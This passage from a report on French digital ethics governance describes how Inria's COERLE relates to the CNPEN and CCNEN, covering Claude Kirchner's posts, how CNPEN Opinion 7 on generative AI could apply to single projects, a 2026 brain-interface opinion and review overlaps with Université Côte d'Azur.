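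The first article of the decree gives the CCNEN three tasks: issuing opinions and recommendations to public authorities, organising public debates, and exchanging ideas with similar bodies abroad (reproduced in Kirchner's conference slides, *Libertés de penser et de s’exprimer*, 2025). None of these involves reviewing individual research projects or supervising the committees that do. The CCNEN may choose its own subjects. The president of the Republic, ministers, universities and some foundations may also refer questions to it, according to its launch announcement, *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (CCNE du Numérique, 2024).

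Ministers propose seven of the 20 members, and six come from scientific research. The others include two senior judges and nominees of bodies such as the CNIL and the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman. Members are unpaid and may serve up to two three-year terms.

By October 2025 the CCNEN had working groups on young people, on Europe, and on digital science and innovation. In February 2026 the CCNEN and the CCNE condemned the addictive design of social networks in a joint declaration, *Les jeunes face aux réseaux sociaux numériques* (CCNE and CCNEN, 2026), and extended the criticism to generative AI and "AI companions". They wanted designers, rather than parents or users, to be responsible for protective default settings. The CCNEN adopted its first full opinion, on brain-computer interfaces, the same month.

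### A seat for Inria, but none for COERLE

Neither the first article of the decree nor the CCNEN's announcements mention any duty for COERLE to consult the CCNEN about a difficult project or to follow its opinions. They don't require the CCNEN to ask COERLE about its cases either. It is unclear whether Inria could refer a question to the CCNEN itself, because the launch announcement mentions higher-education institutions and Inria is a research institute. A partner university or a minister could do so.

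Inria has a formal role in choosing the members of the Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique (CCNEN). Inria's president proposed one member, Mireille Régnier, according to the list of appointments in the Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2025). The committee's press release, *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (CCNEN, 2025), describes Régnier as an Inria research director and the president of COERLE. The decree doesn't mention COERLE, so Inria could propose someone with no connection to it next time. Members are independent of the institutions that propose them, so Régnier does not formally speak for Inria or COERLE.

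The seat is still useful in practice because Régnier can tell the CCNEN which problems recur in real projects and tell COERLE what the CCNEN is worried about. Two other members have similar experience. Alexei Grinbaum chairs the operational digital ethics committee of the CEA, the atomic and alternative energies commission, and Catherine Tessier is responsible for research ethics and integrity at ONERA, the aerospace research office.

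Inserm has a comparable link between two of its own committees. Christine Dosquet chairs its review committee and sits on its separate reflection committee, according to the programme of a 2025 conference, *Contrôler ou libérer nos cerveaux* (Inserm, 2025).

### Kirchner's successive posts

Kirchner has led each of the main committees in this history. His official biography in *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (CCNEN, 2025) gives the dates.

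| Committee | Kirchner's post | Period |
|---|---|---|
| COERLE | President | 2012–2018 |
| CERNA | President | 2018–2020 |
| CNPEN | Director | From its creation in December 2019 |
| CCNEN | President | From February 2025 |

Kirchner also belonged to the CCNE from 2017 to 2023, and was therefore a member of a national ethics committee while still running COERLE.

Kirchner seems to regard these committees as part of a single development. A timeline in the 2025 slides, headed "CCNEN, l'émergence", runs from the creation of the CCNE in 1983 through the Inria and CNRS reports of 2009, COERLE, CERNA and the CNPEN to the CCNEN. The timeline is some evidence that COERLE grew out of the 2009 reports, since Kirchner was closely involved in both, but Kirchner may have included COERLE only because it came next.

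The appointments show that the state repeatedly trusted digital ethics to someone who had reviewed real projects, but not that COERLE influenced the national opinions. Kirchner left COERLE the year before the CNPEN began and about four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Kirchner had no cases involving today's chatbots to draw on. The opinions are also collective work. Kirchner was one of seven people in the working group for the CNPEN's opinion on generative AI, but was not one of the three rapporteurs.

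A simpler explanation for the continuity is that few people in France do this work. Six of the CCNEN's 20 members had also sat on the CNPEN. Showing institutional influence would require something like a national opinion that drew on COERLE's cases, or minutes in which Inria's experience changed a recommendation, and no such document is public.

### Applying Opinion 7 to a single project

In February 2023 Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, asked the CNPEN to examine generative AI. The committee adopted Opinion 7, *Systèmes d’intelligence artificielle générative* (CNPEN, 2023), on 30 June. The opinion contains ten recommendations on design and research and twelve on governance.

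The first ten are mainly for designers, such as an Inria team that trains and publishes a language model. A team that uses a commercial chatbot in a school experiment has much less control, because it cannot change how the company trained the model.

The opinion is advisory, and nothing COERLE has published shows whether the committee uses it. But COERLE reviews both projects and releases, so it could apply many of the ten recommendations at one stage or the other.

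| What the CNPEN asked designers to do | Could COERLE apply it to one project? |
|---|---|
| Analyse design choices that may cause ethical tensions, look for technical remedies and test them in realistic use | Yes, by asking for the analysis in the referral |
| Keep restrictions on a model in proportion to proven risks | Partly, but it would need evidence about the risks |
| Choose good training sources by explicit criteria, and question the use of synthetic data | Yes, if the team comes before training starts |
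| Study how technical settings chosen before training affect the model's behaviour | Hardly, because this is a research programme in itself |
| Measure bias with standard tests and publish the results with the model | Yes, before release |
| Mark the output so that users can tell it from human work | Only where a reliable method exists |
| Discourage users from attributing human qualities to the system | Yes, particularly in studies with children |
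| Look for dangerous emergent behaviour and publish the results with the model | Yes, before release |
| Respect the diversity of languages and cultures | Partly, by questioning the choice of training texts |
| Let users adjust settings such as the randomness of the answers | Often not, because an experiment may need the same settings for everyone |

If a team contacts COERLE only when it is ready to publish a model, the committee can still ask for bias tests, but it is too late to discuss the training data. COERLE would need members or outside experts who could judge the results.

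No project committee could carry out most of the CNPEN's governance recommendations. It wanted a national centre for research and training on AI and society, European guidelines on data protection, and a way of measuring the environmental impact of generative AI. Only governments, regulators or the research community as a whole could provide these.

A few of the CNPEN's recommendations come closer to COERLE's work. The CNPEN wanted designers to understand the risks of misuse before making a model openly available, and COERLE could check this before a release. It also called for rules and ethical reflection on storing people's exchanges with language models. A committee can settle the storage question for a single study, for example by asking the team not to keep the conversations. On education, the CNPEN wanted research into how generative AI affects teaching and children's cognitive development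 before schools adopted it. COERLE can review that research, but it has no say in whether schools wait for the results.

The CNPEN also proposed a shared platform to record good and bad practices. Chatila (2025), one of the opinion's rapporteurs and now a CCNEN member, was still presenting this idea at a talk in Grenoble in November 2025. COERLE's files would be a useful source for such a platform, if Inria were willing to publish them in some form.

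### A proposal to send brain-interface studies to the CPPs

The CCNEN's first opinion affects COERLE more directly than Opinion 7 does. In *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (CCNE and CCNEN, 2026), the two national committees observed that the CPPs, the legally recognised review committees, do not always have the expertise to assess non-medical projects in this field. Local or institutional ethics committees, which currently have no legal status, sometimes review these projects instead.

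The two committees recommended that all research using digital neurotechnologies on people require a CPP's favourable opinion, whether or not it has a medical purpose. They encouraged the CPPs to consult specialists and wanted ethical monitoring to continue during the research.

The brain-computer interface studies that COERLE approved in Bordeaux fit this description. Under the recommendation, COERLE could still advise a team planning a similar study, but the team would also need a CPP's approval. The CCNE and CCNEN present this as a requirement of existing law. That is debatable for a study that only aims to make an interface easier to control, because the CPPs' remit depends on a study's aim.

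COERLE probably knows more about machine learning and brain signals than most CPPs do, but a CPP has legal authority and does not belong to the institute that employs the researchers. Consulting outside specialists would give the CPPs some of the missing expertise, though it might slow the review.

In the opinion, CCNE and CCNEN also want everyone to treat brain recordings as sensitive personal data that may directly identify someone, and want teams to get explicit consent before putting them in an open database. If the recordings can themselves identify people, deleting all the personal details from the Bordeaux EEG database might not make it anonymous.

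The opinion does not bind COERLE yet. When the CCNE and CCNEN published it in April 2026, they asked for the subject to be included in the next national consultation on bioethics and the revision of the bioethics law, which could make its recommendation an obligation. Régnier, COERLE's chair, had been a member of the CCNEN for five months when those present adopted the opinion, which proposes reducing the role of committees like COERLE.

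### Teams shared with a university

Inria shares most of its project-teams with partners such as universities, so many of its researchers may also have access to a university ethics committee. Hcéres noted that Inria was integrating its research centres more closely with nearby universities.

Université Côte d'Azur, in Nice, has had a direct link with COERLE through Jean-Pierre Merlet, a COERLE member who represented Inria on the university's research ethics committee from its creation until he retired. The university then approached the director of the local Inria centre about a replacement, and in February 2024 its academic council appointed Arnaud Legout by 55 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. *Délibération n° 2024-11* (Université Côte d'Azur, 2024) describes the links with COERLE as very beneficial to both committees. It doesn't state whether Legout belongs to COERLE, so the overlap in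 membership may have ended with Merlet.

Under the university's rules, in *Délibération n° 2021-130* (Université Côte d’Azur, 2021), this seat is one of two for people who sit on a university council, a member institution's ethics committee or the animal welfare body. It is not reserved for COERLE. The rules also require members to keep the files they examine secret, so Merlet could share general lessons with COERLE but not the details of a case.

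No published rule determines which committee should review a study by a project-team that Inria shares with a university. Hcéres says COERLE takes referrals from project-teams, without distinguishing between Inria's employees and the university's. At Université Côte d'Azur, permanent staff of the university's research units may submit a project to the university's own committee, so a lecturer in a shared team could probably go to either one.

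If several institutions run a project, the university's own opinion covers only the part that takes place at its site or that its own staff member is responsible for. Suppose a lecturer in Nice tests a social robot with volunteers, and an Inria colleague runs the same test in Bordeaux. The university committee could approve the sessions in Nice, but the team would need another opinion for Bordeaux. COERLE could perhaps review both, but it is unclear whether the university would accept COERLE's opinion for Nice.

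As a result, a team could choose the committee it expects to be more lenient, or each committee could assume that the other had checked the difficult part. The safest course is to ask both committees before recruiting participants. If a study has already begun, the Côte d'Azur committee will consider it only if the researchers explain the delay and confirm that they can still change the protocol.
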